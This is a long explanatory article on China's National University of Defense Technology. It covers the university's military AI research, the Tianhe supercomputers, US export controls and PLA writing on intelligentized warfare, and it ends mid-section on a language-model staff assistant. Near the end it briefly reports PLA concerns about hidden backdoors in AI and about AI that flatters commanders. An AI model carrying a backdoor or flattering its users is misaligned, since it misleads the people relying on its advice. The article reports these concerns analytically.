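# The National University of Defense Technology and Chinese military AI

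## The university and its AI research

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT, 国防科技大学) is a science and engineering university in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. It is part of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party and of China, and answers to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA and is chaired by Xi Jinping. Foreigners mostly know it for the Tianhe supercomputers. Its staff also train officers and work on driverless vehicles, radar, robots and software. NUDT is separate from the National Defence University, the PLA's highest military school.

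### From Harbin to Changsha

NUDT traces its history to 1953, when the PLA opened its Military Academy of Engineering in Harbin, in the far north-east. The PLA still uses the old academy's fame in its recruitment publicity. 中国军号's *你的“梦中情校”已就位* (2026), an advertisement for a recruitment broadcast, presents the Harbin school as new China's first higher academy of military engineering. The main body moved south to Changsha in 1970, when Beijing feared war with the Soviet Union, and became the Changsha Institute of Technology. It took its present name in 1978.

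The university's last big change came in 2017, when the Central Military Commission merged five other military colleges into it as part of Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces. The colleges covered international relations, defence information, communications, electronic engineering, and meteorology and oceanography. The university also absorbed a research institute from the commission's equipment department. NUDT is now much broader than the engineering school that built the first Tianhe machines, so its output before and after 2017 is not directly comparable.

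The university says on its English website that it has 14 colleges and institutes, 61 undergraduate programmes and more than 4,000 faculty. Much of the AI research discussed below comes from three colleges: Intelligence Science and Technology (vehicles, robots, brain signals), Electronic Science and Technology (radar and target recognition), and Computer Science and Technology (software and the supercomputers).

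The president is Lei Yongjun, a major general who specialises in solid rocket motors. Many reference entries are out of date and still name Li Xiang, who took the post in 2019. *国防科技大学校长调整* (2026), a short item in China Youth Daily (中国青年报), revealed the change, citing a university web post about Lei's visit to two Changsha schools on 26 June. Lei had earlier run NUDT's aerospace and electronic science colleges and, from January 2024, the Rocket Force's engineering university.

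The timing raises the question of whether Li was purged. *PLA Watch #18* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026) reports that three defence scientists disappeared from the Chinese Academy of Engineering's roster in March 2026, and that a fighter designer's profile disappeared from the Chinese Academy of Sciences website two days later. In August, two successive heads of the Central Military Commission's science commission lost their academy places, according to Caixin's *Ex-Directors of China’s Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026). The Central Military Commission itself has lost five of its seven members, according to InternetUA's *Китай створив військові коледжі для ШІ та безпілотників* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. But *PLA Watch #18* does not list Li among those removed, and the China Youth Daily item recounts Li's career, including the academy election,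 with no hint of disgrace. Li was 58, and an ordinary retirement or transfer would look the same from outside.

### A car on the expressway

NUDT's best-known AI experiment took place on 14 July 2011, when a modified Hongqi HQ3 saloon drove itself from Changsha to Wuhan. Chinese press accounts, which relied on the team's figures, put the distance at 286 kilometres and the time at 3 hours 22 minutes, an average of about 85 kilometres an hour. The car overtook other vehicles 67 times. A person took over for 2.24 kilometres, or 0.78 per cent of the route.

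The car found its way with cameras and laser radar and, by those accounts, without satellite navigation. Such a system repeats a loop many times a second. Software picks out the lane markings in the camera image and estimates where the car is between them. Range sensors measure the distance and closing speed of the traffic ahead. A decision program then selects whether to stay in lane, slow down or overtake, and turns that choice into a path and a target speed. A controller compares the car's position and speed with the target and corrects the steering, throttle and brake in proportion to the error.

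The 2011 drive was serious engineering for its time. The team kept perception, decision and control working together for over three hours in real traffic, at speeds where a one-second lapse meant more than 20 metres travelled. The drive showed much less about safety. If accidents happen at random at a constant rate, 286 kilometres without one shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below roughly one accident every 95 kilometres. Human drivers typically go hundreds of thousands of kilometres between crashes.

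The share of the distance driven by computer also doesn't show why the human took over, which matters most. The percentage would be the same for two kilometres of roadworks as for two kilometres of near-collisions. An expressway, with marked lanes and no oncoming traffic or pedestrians, is also easier to drive than the shelled dirt track a supply truck might have to use. The drive is therefore evidence that NUDT had a capable research group, but not that it had a military vehicle. Because it dates from 2011, it is also weak evidence of how NUDT now compares with the companies whose driverless taxis carry paying passengers in Chinese and American cities.

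### Robots that play football

The same part of the university fields NuBot, a robot football team founded in 2004. It plays in the Middle Size League of RoboCup, an international contest, where teams of five wheeled robots play on an indoor pitch. The league is a good research problem because each robot must carry its own sensors and computer, nobody may steer it during play, and the robots may communicate by radio.

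A robot in this league first has to work out where it is. NuBot's robots have used a camera pointed at a curved mirror to see in all directions, and matched the white field lines they see against a map of the pitch. The robots then share what they see, since one may see the ball when another's view is blocked. They must also divide up roles such as attacker and defender. A standard way to do this is to give each pairing of robot *i* and role *j* a number *c*(*i*, *j*), such as the time the robot would need to reach the position, and pick the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total. The team recalculates as the ball moves and these numbers change.

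The calculation that assigns football robots to roles can also assign warehouse robots to shelves, rescue robots to collapsed buildings, or drones to targets or patrol sectors. This is why research on cooperating robots is called dual-use. NuBot's members have published papers and simulation code that anyone, including foreign armies, can download.

However, RoboCup conditions are much milder than those on a battlefield. The robots know the field's dimensions in advance, play on a flat floor, and face opponents that are not allowed to jam their radios or fire on them. A winning team has solved coordination under these conditions, but NUDT's football results do not show whether it has applied the methods in harder ones.

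### Reading brains and radar images

Hu Dewen's group, also in the intelligence college, studies brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands. In the usual method, which needs no surgery, a cap of electrodes records faint voltages on the scalp while the user looks at a screen of flickering symbols. If each symbol flickers at a different rate, the rate of the one the user is looking at appears in the recording, and software can use it to identify the symbol. Software can also identify the symbol from a voltage bump that occurs about a third of a second after something the user is waiting for appears. The group has built spellers that combine the two signals. The technology would most obviously help disabled patients. It might also help a soldier whose hands are full, though it is slow compared with a joystick or a spoken order, and the user has to keep looking at the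 screen.

Automatic target recognition is much more closely related to weapons. A computer identifies an object, such as a ship, a launcher or a type of tank, from radar or infrared data. NUDT has a national key laboratory for this in the electronic science college, which Li Xiang headed before leading the university. Much of the open work uses synthetic aperture radar, in which an aircraft or satellite sends out pulses as it moves and a computer combines the echoes into an image, even at night or through cloud. The software cuts out a small patch around each bright object, reduces it to numerical features and compares these with what it learned from labelled examples.

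Programs that recognise vehicles in radar images are limited by the labelled examples available to train them. A tank's radar image changes with the viewing angle, the ground beneath it and anything the crew has attached to the hull, and armies do not give their enemies thousands of labelled images of their vehicles. Researchers everywhere, including those at NUDT, have therefore relied on MSTAR, a public American data set from the 1990s. In its standard test, a program is trained on images of ten vehicle types taken at a radar angle of 17 degrees and must recognise the same types at 15 degrees. Programs now score above 99 per cent, but that figure has little bearing on how well they would recognise a camouflaged launcher in a forest, and it is not a kill probability.

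NUDT physicists also work on quantum navigation, which uses atoms to measure rotation and acceleration so that a vehicle can track its position without satellites.

### Software that must not fail

Wang Ji of the computer college works on what Chinese researchers call high-confidence software, meaning programs whose correctness has been checked mathematically as well as by testing. Testing runs a program on some inputs but cannot cover them all. Wang's colleague Chen Liqian specialises in abstract interpretation, which covers every input at once by tracking ranges instead of single values.

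If a program divides by *x* − *y*, and both numbers lie between 0 and 10, an analysis that tracks only those ranges will compute that *x* − *y* lies between −10 and 10. That range includes zero, so the analysis raises an alarm about a possible division by zero. If an earlier line guarantees that *x* is at least *y* + 1, the alarm is false. A finer analysis that also tracks relations between variables computes that *x* − *y* is at least 1 and raises no alarm. The research consists largely of making the finer analysis fast enough for large programs, because coarser analysis overwhelms engineers with false alarms.

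This is not machine learning, and it does not transfer easily to neural networks, because nobody can write a formula that defines correctly recognising a tank. It still matters for military AI because any learned component in a missile or drone sits inside a large body of conventional code that has to work.

The public knows about Wang's purpose from a propaganda campaign. The Communist Party gave Wang, who kept working after losing both legs to illness, the title "Model of the Times", and a team of speakers toured seven provinces and cities in late 2026. *跨越山海的回响* (张, 卫 and 许, 2026) covered the tour for the PLA's newspaper. One speaker, a doctoral student of Wang's, said the professor teaches that the final aim of research is to generate combat power, not to publish papers. The article is written to inspire and names no weapon that runs the group's software, but it states very directly what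 the PLA wants its scientists to believe.

### Military-civil fusion

NUDT works with civilian organisations under military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology, people and money between the civilian economy and the military. In July 2026 it held its fourth annual defence technology forum in Changsha, jointly with the PLA's Academy of Military Science and China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned firm. 王 and 邱 (2026), in *第四届国防科技高地论坛在长沙举行*, reported that 19 academicians and more than 800 specialists, officials and students attended. The theme was aerospace, with talks on lunar exploration, computing in space and carbon fibre. The organisers published a list of open scientific problems and arranged special issues with civilian journals, so that civilian researchers could learn which problems the armed forces want solved and where to submit their work.

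The PLA also acquires AI through purchasing. In September 2025, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an analysis of 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA had announced in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to hundreds of suppliers, including private companies and civilian universities as well as state arms makers. NUDT can now draw on a much wider pool of partners than a military university could a generation ago, but it is no longer the PLA's obvious source of AI.

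### Training officers

Most undergraduates arrive from secondary school and leave as officers. The 2026 plan provided for 2,177 cadets, 2,013 men and 164 women (刘, 2026, *招2177人！国防科技大学2026年招收普通高中毕业生计划（生长军官本科学员）发布*). They had to be between 16 and 20 and pass political, medical and academic checks. Applicants from the science stream received 1,864 of the places. The totals do not show how many cadets will study AI, so they are a poor guide to the supply of AI officers.

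The university also retrains serving military personnel. *国防科技大学某基地体系培养打仗型专业人才* (荆 and 苏, 2026) describes a short course on military networks, now in its fourth run, at an NUDT base that the PLA's newspaper does not name. Trainees bring problems from their own units. They work first in simulation, then on real equipment, then in a combined exercise where teams fight each other for control of a virtual battlefield. A Rocket Force trainee spoke about countering small, low-flying drones. Together the participants researched more than 60 topics, including AI support for command, and after the exercise they made proposals on using large AI models in battle.

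One of them recommended AI as a way to speed up battlefield assessment and planning considerably. The newspaper gives no times, error rates or comparison with staff working unaided, so the remark shows only what officers hope for from AI. Unlike a journal paper, the course puts NUDT's teaching in front of people who will be back with combat units within weeks and who tell its teachers about the difficulties they face.

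AI is also changing the university's teaching. In *The Focus, Methods, and Implementation Approaches of AI Empowering Innovation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), from NUDT's college of basic military and political education, discuss courses in military theory. They recommend commercial Chinese chatbots such as Doubao for preparing seminars, digital avatars of historical commanders as debating partners, and automatic marking. They also propose collecting data from cameras and students' wristbands to judge how a class is going. The paper reads more as a plan than a report of results. Its examples come largely from unnamed institutions, and it gives no figure to support its claim that automatic marking greatly cut teachers' workload.

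Like NUDT, other PLA schools are training officers for this work. At the end of September 2026, the army's engineering university opened a college of unmanned and intelligent engineering.

### Counting papers

Outside analysts have mostly assessed the overall quality of the university's AI research with quantitative measures, such as citation counts. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, runs a Critical Technology Tracker that calculates each country's and institution's share of the most-cited 10 percent of papers published on a given technology over five years. In the August 2024 edition, China led in 57 of 64 technologies. CSET has also used publication data, along with graduate numbers and the procurement notices described above.

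Anyone can repeat these methods, and citations at least filter out papers that nobody found useful, but the results need careful interpretation for NUDT. The 2017 merger moved whole colleges under its name, which would raise its paper count even if researchers wrote no more than before. Papers tend to be cited more when they cover popular subjects or present work that others can build on, which favours a public benchmark over a classified sensor. Procurement notices record what the PLA buys from suppliers, so they may omit work that a PLA university does under orders.

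Years of work separate a paper from a weapon, and that work leaves little public trace. Someone has to shrink the program to fit a missile's computer, collect data from the real sensor, test it against jamming and decoys, buy it in quantity and teach units to use it. Some projects fail at each of these steps, and others are never published because they succeeded. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study, warns that it is hard to form a full picture of how far either the American or the Chinese military has come in developing and adopting AI. A high publication count shows that NUDT has people who could help build military AI systems, but finding out whether they have done so would require test records, unit equipment lists or drone wreckage.

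## The Tianhe supercomputers and the US Entity List

NUDT built China's first supercomputer and later two that ranked first in the world. In February 2015 the US government put the university on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply organisations on the list with specified goods and technology. American officials suspected that China was using the machines for nuclear weapons work. Intel could no longer sell NUDT the chips for a planned upgrade, so the university completed the upgrade with a chip of its own.

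### From Yinhe to Tianhe

Deng Xiaoping approved the first project in 1978, and Ci Yungui led the design. Yinhe-1 ("Galaxy") appeared in 1983 and could carry out 100 million operations a second. NUDT's Ruibo Wang writes in *Tianhe-3 and the exascale road in China* that it was used for oil exploration and weather forecasting. Yinhe-2 reached a billion operations a second. Wang dates it to 1994, but the timeline in *China's Efforts on Supercomputing* (2019) gives 1992, perhaps because one counts from completion and the other from regular use. Yinhe-3 followed in 1997. It reached 13 billion operations a second and used processors of the American MIPS design.

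The Tianhe ("Milky Way") machines are many thousands of times faster, so their speeds are given in petaflops. One petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations per second. The speeds below are results on Linpack, a test in which the computer solves a very large set of linear equations.

| Machine | Year | Linpack speed (petaflops) | Main processors | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-1 | 2009 | 0.56 | Intel Xeon | AMD graphics chips |
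| Tianhe-1A | 2010 | 2.57 | Intel Xeon | Nvidia graphics chips |
| Tianhe-2 | 2013 | 33.86 | Intel Xeon | Intel Xeon Phi |
| Tianhe-2A | 2018 | 61.44 | Intel Xeon | NUDT Matrix-2000 |

Tianhe-1A took first place in the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, in November 2010 and held it until the following June. Tianhe-2 came first on six lists in a row, from June 2013 to November 2015, and lost the lead in June 2016. TOP500 (2013) now labels the 2013 machine "Tianhe-2A" as well, so only the chip names in the entry distinguish Tianhe-2 from Tianhe-2A.

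Yang Xuejun led the Tianhe-1 project, then served as NUDT's president from 2011 to 2017 before leaving to head the PLA's Academy of Military Science. Liao Xiangke was chief designer of Tianhe-2. Lu Yutong, who had worked on Yinhe-2's software as an undergraduate, was design director of both Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, according to Asian Scientist's *The Race To Exascale*. NUDT's computer college has two main laboratories for supercomputing research, one for parallel and distributed processing and one for high-performance computing.

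### How the chips share the work

A supercomputer consists of thousands of smaller computers, called nodes, that work on one problem. In a weather model, each node simulates a block of the atmosphere. The node's main processor runs the operating system and handles steps that depend on one another, while an accelerator, a chip designed for repetitive arithmetic, quickly does large numbers of similar calculations. After each time step, neighbouring nodes exchange the values along the edges of their blocks over the interconnect, the machine's internal network, and the chips sit idle if this exchange is slow.

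Tianhe-2 had 16,000 nodes, each with two Intel Xeons and three Intel Xeon Phi accelerators. The accelerators supplied about 88 per cent of its theoretical peak of 54.9 petaflops and the Xeons supplied the rest, so nearly all the arithmetic ran on American chips. NUDT contributed the interconnect, the operating system and 4,096 processors of its own design for the front end, where users submit their jobs.

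The Next Platform, a trade publication, argued in 2015 that the interconnect was the key to Tianhe-2's performance and that most observers had overlooked it. Any customer with enough money could have bought 80,000 Intel chips, but few could have made them work together on one problem.

### The 2015 decision

The listing took effect on 18 February 2015 and covered NUDT and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, justified it in *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) on the grounds that NUDT had used American chips and boards to produce Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and that these machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities".

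The bureau did not disclose who believed this or why, and it named no weapons laboratory or program. The listing process did not require it to. A committee of officials from several departments decides on listings by majority vote, and it needs only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that an organisation has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or may do so. The notice is therefore evidence only of what the US government suspected, but the suspicion is plausible. China stopped nuclear tests in 1996, so its weapons designers need simulations, as their American counterparts do, and NUDT itself gave "government security applications" as one purpose of Tianhe-2.

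Exporters now needed a licence to send any of the four organisations anything subject to US export regulations, however ordinary. The bureau said it would consider applications for these licences case by case, but it set a presumption of denial for the seven Pakistani and Emirati names in the same notice.

Intel said in April 2015 that the Commerce Department had told it in August 2014, before the listing, that it needed a licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for certain Chinese supercomputers. Intel applied, and the department refused. NUDT may therefore have had several months' warning.

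The university barely responded in public. Wang wrote in slides that the plan changed "due to some reasons". Beijing usually argues that Washington uses the Entity List to hold back Chinese technology by stretching the idea of national security.

### Did the ban delay China or help it?

NUDT had intended to replace Tianhe-2's accelerators in 2015 with Knights Landing, the next generation of Xeon Phi, and so reach a peak of about 100 petaflops. It finished the upgrade at the end of 2017 with Matrix-2000, an accelerator designed at the university. Each Matrix-2000 has four groups of 32 cores, and each core does 16 operations per clock cycle at 1.2 billion cycles a second:

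4 × 32 × 16 × 1.2 billion ≈ 2.46 trillion operations per second

Each Tianhe-2A node has two Matrix-2000 accelerators and two Xeon processors, with a combined peak of about 5.34 teraflops, so 17,792 nodes give 95 petaflops. TOP500 lists a slightly higher peak of 100.7 petaflops for the finished machine and a Linpack speed of 61.44 petaflops.

People who think the ban worked can point to the two lost years. Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who helps run the ranking, attended the launch and reported that NUDT had hoped to finish by 2016 but ran into delays, according to HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A will use proprietary accelerator, boast 94 petaflops peak* (2017). The new chip also needed its own compilers and libraries, and users had to adapt programs they had tuned for Xeon Phi. Tianhe-2 was already known for being hard to program.

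The ban itself probably delayed the upgrade by about a year and a half, rather than two years. Intel did not put Knights Landing on general sale until June 2016, so the original plan would have slipped too unless NUDT had received early chips. China kept first place in the ranking despite the ban. Tianhe-2 held it until June 2016, when Sunway TaihuLight, from a different Chinese team, scored 93 petaflops with Chinese processors. An upgraded Tianhe-2 with Intel chips would probably have managed a little over 60.

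The case that the ban helped begins with the Matrix-2000 chip, which Dongarra judged to be about level with Knights Landing and an impressive result for the time taken. The upgraded machine was 81 per cent faster on Linpack than the old one and drew only 4 per cent more power. Wang's slides show energy efficiency almost tripling, from 1.9 to 5.4 billion operations per second per watt, but they use measured speed for the old machine and theoretical peak for the new one. With measured speed for both, the rise is from 1.9 to 3.3. Intel abandoned the Xeon Phi line in 2018, so if NUDT had been able to keep buying those chips, it would have needed a replacement soon afterwards and had less experience of making one.

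The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer* (2017) says the American ban led NUDT to develop the chip, but that depends on when the design began. The same publication's earlier article is more persuasive. Lu presented the accelerator in Frankfurt in July 2015, five months after the listing. Its stated speed, about 2.4 trillion operations per second, was nearly the same as the finished chip's. Five months is too short to design such a chip from nothing, and the university had worked on similar signal-processing chips for years. NUDT still had a good deal of work to do, however, because Lu's version was to support high-bandwidth memory, whereas the finished chip used ordinary memory.

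The ban most likely delayed one machine and gave an existing chip project a large customer it would not otherwise have had. It didn't make NUDT independent. Tianhe-2A kept Intel's Xeons and needed 3,584 more of them than Tianhe-2 because it has 1,792 more nodes. The additional Xeons may have been spares bought before 2015. NUDT told Dongarra that a Chinese factory had made Matrix-2000, but would not disclose the manufacturing process.

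If the American suspicion was right, the ban also did little about the weapons work. Tianhe-2 went on running at 33.9 petaflops throughout.

### Phytium, Kylin and the later rules

A processor line and an operating system that began at NUDT have spread much further than its supercomputers. Its FeiTeng processors, including those in Tianhe-2's front end, led to Phytium, a company that China Electronics Corporation and local partners set up in Tianjin in 2014. Phytium's chips use the instruction set of Arm, a British firm. Kylin, the operating system on Tianhe-2, began as a state-funded NUDT project in the early 2000s, and a company in the China Electronics group now sells it. Government offices can run Kylin on Phytium chips instead of using Windows and Intel processors.

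The United States tightened the rules in stages. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) reported that NUDT had kept buying under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, from four addresses not on the list. The bureau added the alias and the addresses. It also replaced case-by-case review of licences for NUDT with a presumption of denial, though this change appears only in the table at the end of the notice. The notice describes the suspected work as simulation of nuclear explosions and other military simulation, which is more precise than the 2015 wording.

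The United States added Phytium to the Entity List in April 2021, along with six other entities, including the supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou (Federal Register, 2021). That week the Washington Post reported that a Chinese military research centre was using a computer with Phytium chips to simulate hypersonic flight, and that TSMC made the chips in Taiwan. Phytium designed its own chips but depended on TSMC's factory, which used many American tools, to make them. TSMC then stopped taking new orders from the company.

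The Commerce Department used that dependence much more widely in October 2022. Its new rule defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within about 1,180 cubic metres. Tianhe-2A's peak is almost exactly at the first threshold. The department also marked certain organisations on the Entity List with "footnote 4". Foreign companies now need a licence to supply those organisations with many products made using American technology, even if the products contain no American parts.

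NUDT is one of them. *National University of Defense Technology (NUDT)* (2026), a page in a trade-screening database, shows NUDT's entry as of the end of April 2026, with footnote 4, a presumption of denial, four aliases and eight addresses. In January 2026 the Trump administration began to allow some exports of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China, but this did not lift the restrictions on listed organisations.

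### Tianhe-3 and LineShine

NUDT's next accelerator, Matrix-3000, was to reach more than 10 trillion operations a second. Wang's plan for Tianhe-3 put eight accelerators on each blade, 32 blades in each frame, four frames in each cabinet and 100 cabinets in the machine. At 10 trillion operations a second each, the accelerators would total 1,024 petaflops, just over one exaflop. NUDT had already installed a 512-node prototype in Tianjin in 2018.

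It is hard to establish what became of this plan because China stopped submitting its fastest machines to the ranking. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* dates the withdrawal to around 2021, after several additions to the Entity List, and reports that Tianhe-3 is known only through scientific papers. In December 2023 the Guangzhou centre unveiled Tianhe Xingyi. Lockwood, in *Tianhe-3*, treats the two as the same exascale-class computer. Data Center Dynamics' *China unveils Tianhe Xingyi supercomputer*, however, repeats a claim that Tianhe Xingyi has twice the performance of Tianhe-2, which would be far less than an exaflop. The two accounts can't both be right unless the claim was a deliberate understatement.

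China returned to the ranking in June 2026 and took first place with LineShine, a machine at the Shenzhen centre. LineShine reached 2.198 exaflops, about 36 times the speed of Tianhe-2A, and was still first in November (TOP500, 2026). It is not an NUDT machine. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) credits the Shenzhen centre and a local company, "with partners". NUDT's influence is indirect. LineShine runs Kylin, and its chief designer is Lu Yutong, now a professor at Sun Yat-sen University (Shenzhen Government Online, 2026). The Shenzhen centre installed LineShine despite having been on the Entity List since 2021.

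### Simulation and AI training

A high Linpack score is weak evidence that a supercomputer is good at AI. To simulate an explosion or the flow of air over a missile, a program divides space into small cells and calculates how pressure, temperature and velocity change in each one over a very short time, then repeats this many thousands of times. Halving the width of the cells makes eight times as many cells and usually requires time steps half as long, so the work grows sixteenfold. Rounding errors can build up from step to step, so these programs mostly use 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits.

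Training an AI model consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which don't need to be very precise. Developers typically use 16-bit numbers, which are accurate to about three digits, or even shorter ones. AI chips have special circuits for this arithmetic, but the Matrix-2000 does not. It supports 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic but not 16-bit, according to WikiChip's *Matrix-2000*.

Tianhe-2A's 35,584 accelerators have a combined 32-bit peak of about 170 petaflops. One Nvidia H200 has a 16-bit peak of nearly one petaflop, so about 170 of them match the whole machine on paper. At a price that one Chinese university paid in October 2026, those chips would cost about 75 million yuan, compared with 2.4 billion yuan for the original Tianhe-2. The comparison is crude because it leaves out servers and networking and sets a newer chip against an older one. But it shows why a military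 laboratory that wants to train AI models would prefer a few racks of Nvidia chips to a machine like Tianhe-2A.

LineShine has a milder form of the same weakness. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that on a version of Linpack that allows lower-precision numbers, LineShine ran 3.6 times as fast as on the standard test and came fourth. El Capitan, the American machine it had overtaken, ran 9.2 times as fast as on its own standard test and came first. The big technology companies mostly keep their AI clusters out of the ranking. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, quoted in The Express Tribune (2026), says LineShine would not make the top five if they took part. Matrix-3000 should suit AI better, since Wang's design included 16-bit arithmetic, but NUDT has not published how many it has or what it trains on them.

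### Is NUDT buying Nvidia chips?

A US congressional commission concluded in November 2026 that China's military was seeking advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons because Chinese chips still lagged, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). Baptista's Reuters report, *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), uses 26 procurement and corporate records to show how listed institutions obtain these chips. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does missile and aircraft research, bought two H200s from a local supplier for 874,700 yuan and rented time on servers with eight H200s each to adapt AI models. Beihang University, another defence-oriented school, bought four older Nvidia chips.

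Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reported that the Jinan supercomputing centre, listed alongside Phytium in 2021, also bought Nvidia products. The order was worth only 148,500 yuan, and the notice did not specify how many graphics cards it covered or whether they were a version made for the Chinese market.

These purchases are small. Northwestern Polytechnical's two H200s went to a management school and do not amount to a weapons program, and eight rented chips are enough to adapt an existing model but not to train a leading one. But the purchases show that an institution on the Entity List can still get Nvidia chips when a domestic reseller has some in stock.

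Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that military-linked Chinese laboratories were seeking Nvidia chips. The purchases above don't show whether NUDT was among these laboratories, because other institutions made them all. NUDT has the same motive, and as a PLA unit it can buy through military channels that disclose less than a civilian university must. Access to these channels would make a purchase harder to detect, but it is not evidence that NUDT made one.

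## What its scholars write about AI in war and about limits on it

Most NUDT scholars who write about military AI describe what it could do for Chinese commanders and weapons. A smaller group also writes about the technology's dangers and about arms control. Its best-known member is Zhu Qichao, a professor of strategic studies. They all write as individual scholars, so their articles are not PLA policy.

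### Intelligentized warfare

In 2020 Xi Jinping summed up the PLA's modernisation as mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the American think tank RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain how each step builds on the last. Mechanization supplies modern weapons in quantity. Informatization connects them and collects data from them. Intelligentization uses AI to handle this data and to automate some of the weapons. PLA authors expect the result to be intelligentized warfare (智能化战争).

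In such a war, satellites, ships and drones would supply data, and algorithms would pick out and label the objects in it. Other software would propose responses. A commander would choose one, and crewed or unmanned forces would carry it out and report back, starting the next cycle. PLA authors often call this cycle by its American name, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). The side that completes it faster can act before its opponent has understood the previous move.

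The commander's thinking time limits how much AI can speed up each round. Suppose a round takes 30 minutes, 15 of which the commander spends thinking. If AI does everything else ten times as fast, the round takes 16.5 minutes, and the commander's thinking accounts for 91 per cent of it. Any large further gain has to come from the commander thinking for less time or handing decisions to the machine. PLA authors want both the speed and the commander's authority, and they rarely say which they would give up.

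NUDT scholars helped to popularise the idea of intelligentized warfare early on. In January 2017, Zhu and two co-authors, one of them from the National Defence University, wrote in PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, that AI was opening the door to it. That October, Xi told the party congress to speed up military intelligentization. But many others contributed to the idea. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), an early American history of the idea, took its title from a phrase that an officer at an army college used for the point where people can no longer keep up with machines in combat.

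The Academy of Military Science has more say over doctrine than NUDT because its job is to develop the PLA's theory of war. NUDT scholars tend to write about the technology and what it makes possible. Shi Haiming, an NUDT associate professor quoted in China Policy's *military AI key to future wars*, describes AI as a cluster of technologies that will upgrade the entire military chain. Fu Wanjuan, an NUDT professor quoted by Wang and colleagues, writes that the PLA aims to gain a generational lead over the forces of developed countries. Three other NUDT researchers in the same study expect unmanned systems to match crewed ones in number and later to become the main actors in war. None of these forecasts includes a date or a way to test it.

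### What a journal article counts for

The rules that govern PLA operations are mostly secret. The Central Military Commission issued an outline for joint operations in November 2020, for example, but did not publish the text. Outsiders therefore rely on textbooks, newspapers and journals, which vary in authority.

*Science of Military Strategy*, a National Defence University textbook, is probably the most authoritative of the open texts. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) argues that the 2020 edition marked a decisive turn in doctrine by making intelligentized warfare the main model of future conflict. That may overstate the change, since a textbook shows what officers learn, which may differ from the orders they will get. PLA Daily comes next. *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) points out that nothing appears in the newspaper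 without institutional approval. A journal article has been approved by an editor and checked for secrets, but nobody in the PLA has to act on it.

Journals are still worth reading. CSET reviewed 58 articles from 2016 to 2020 and argued that high-level plans are a poor guide to AI development in practice, and that the officers and engineers who do the work give a better one. An engineer who complains about bad data in a journal is telling colleagues something they need to know, while a ministry spokesman has an audience abroad.

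NUDT publishes several journals. The *Journal of National University of Defense Technology* (国防科技大学学报) carries engineering papers, and *Computer Engineering & Science* (计算机工程与科学) comes from the computer college. *National Defense Technology* (国防科技) has more on policy and strategy. NUDT scholars write for a wider military readership in *China Military Science* (中国军事科学), which the Academy of Military Science publishes.

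### Joint decisions by people and machines

In August 2026 scholars from the Army Engineering University and NUDT published an article in *China Military Science* on how people and machines should make decisions together. They proposed that the PLA strengthen joint decision-making and use algorithms and large amounts of data to help commanders process information and develop plans, according to InternetUA's *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (2026), a Ukrainian version of what appears to be a Bloomberg story. Commanders would still be in charge of the plans under this proposal.

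Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who runs the Army Engineering University and is a different person from NUDT's Zhu Qichao, went further in another article in the same issue. The general wanted algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. A commander can ignore software that digests reports, but can at most interrupt software that makes decisions in real time. The disagreement between two articles in one issue of the PLA's leading journal suggests that the PLA has not settled the question, or at least allows its authors to disagree about it in print.

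PLA writers are fairly open about what could go wrong. Bresnick's CSET study, described earlier, drew its account of problems with data, sensors, testing and trustworthiness from 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022. Wang and colleagues read more recent articles and found further concerns about commanders who know too little about AI, hidden backdoors, and "information cocoons", in which software keeps showing people what fits their existing view. The South China Morning Post reported that a June 2026 article in PLA Daily called AI that flatters its users a severe threat to command decisions. Morris and colleagues found that PLA authors also worry that, after repeated errors, officers might stop believing the system even when it is right.

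Better software would not solve all of this. *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms"), an October 2026 article in PLA Daily, argues that firearms, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war by themselves, and that armies also had to change their organisation, tactics and command. The officer training described in the first section is one attempt to make such changes.

### A language model as staff officer

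A team led by Bo Huang of NUDT published a more concrete proposal in March 2026 in *Command Control & Simulation*, a journal run by a research institute of the state shipbuilding industry. The team connected large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to a battalion command system. Much as a staff officer would, the software reads incoming reports, picks out the important ones and points out what the commander still doesn't know.

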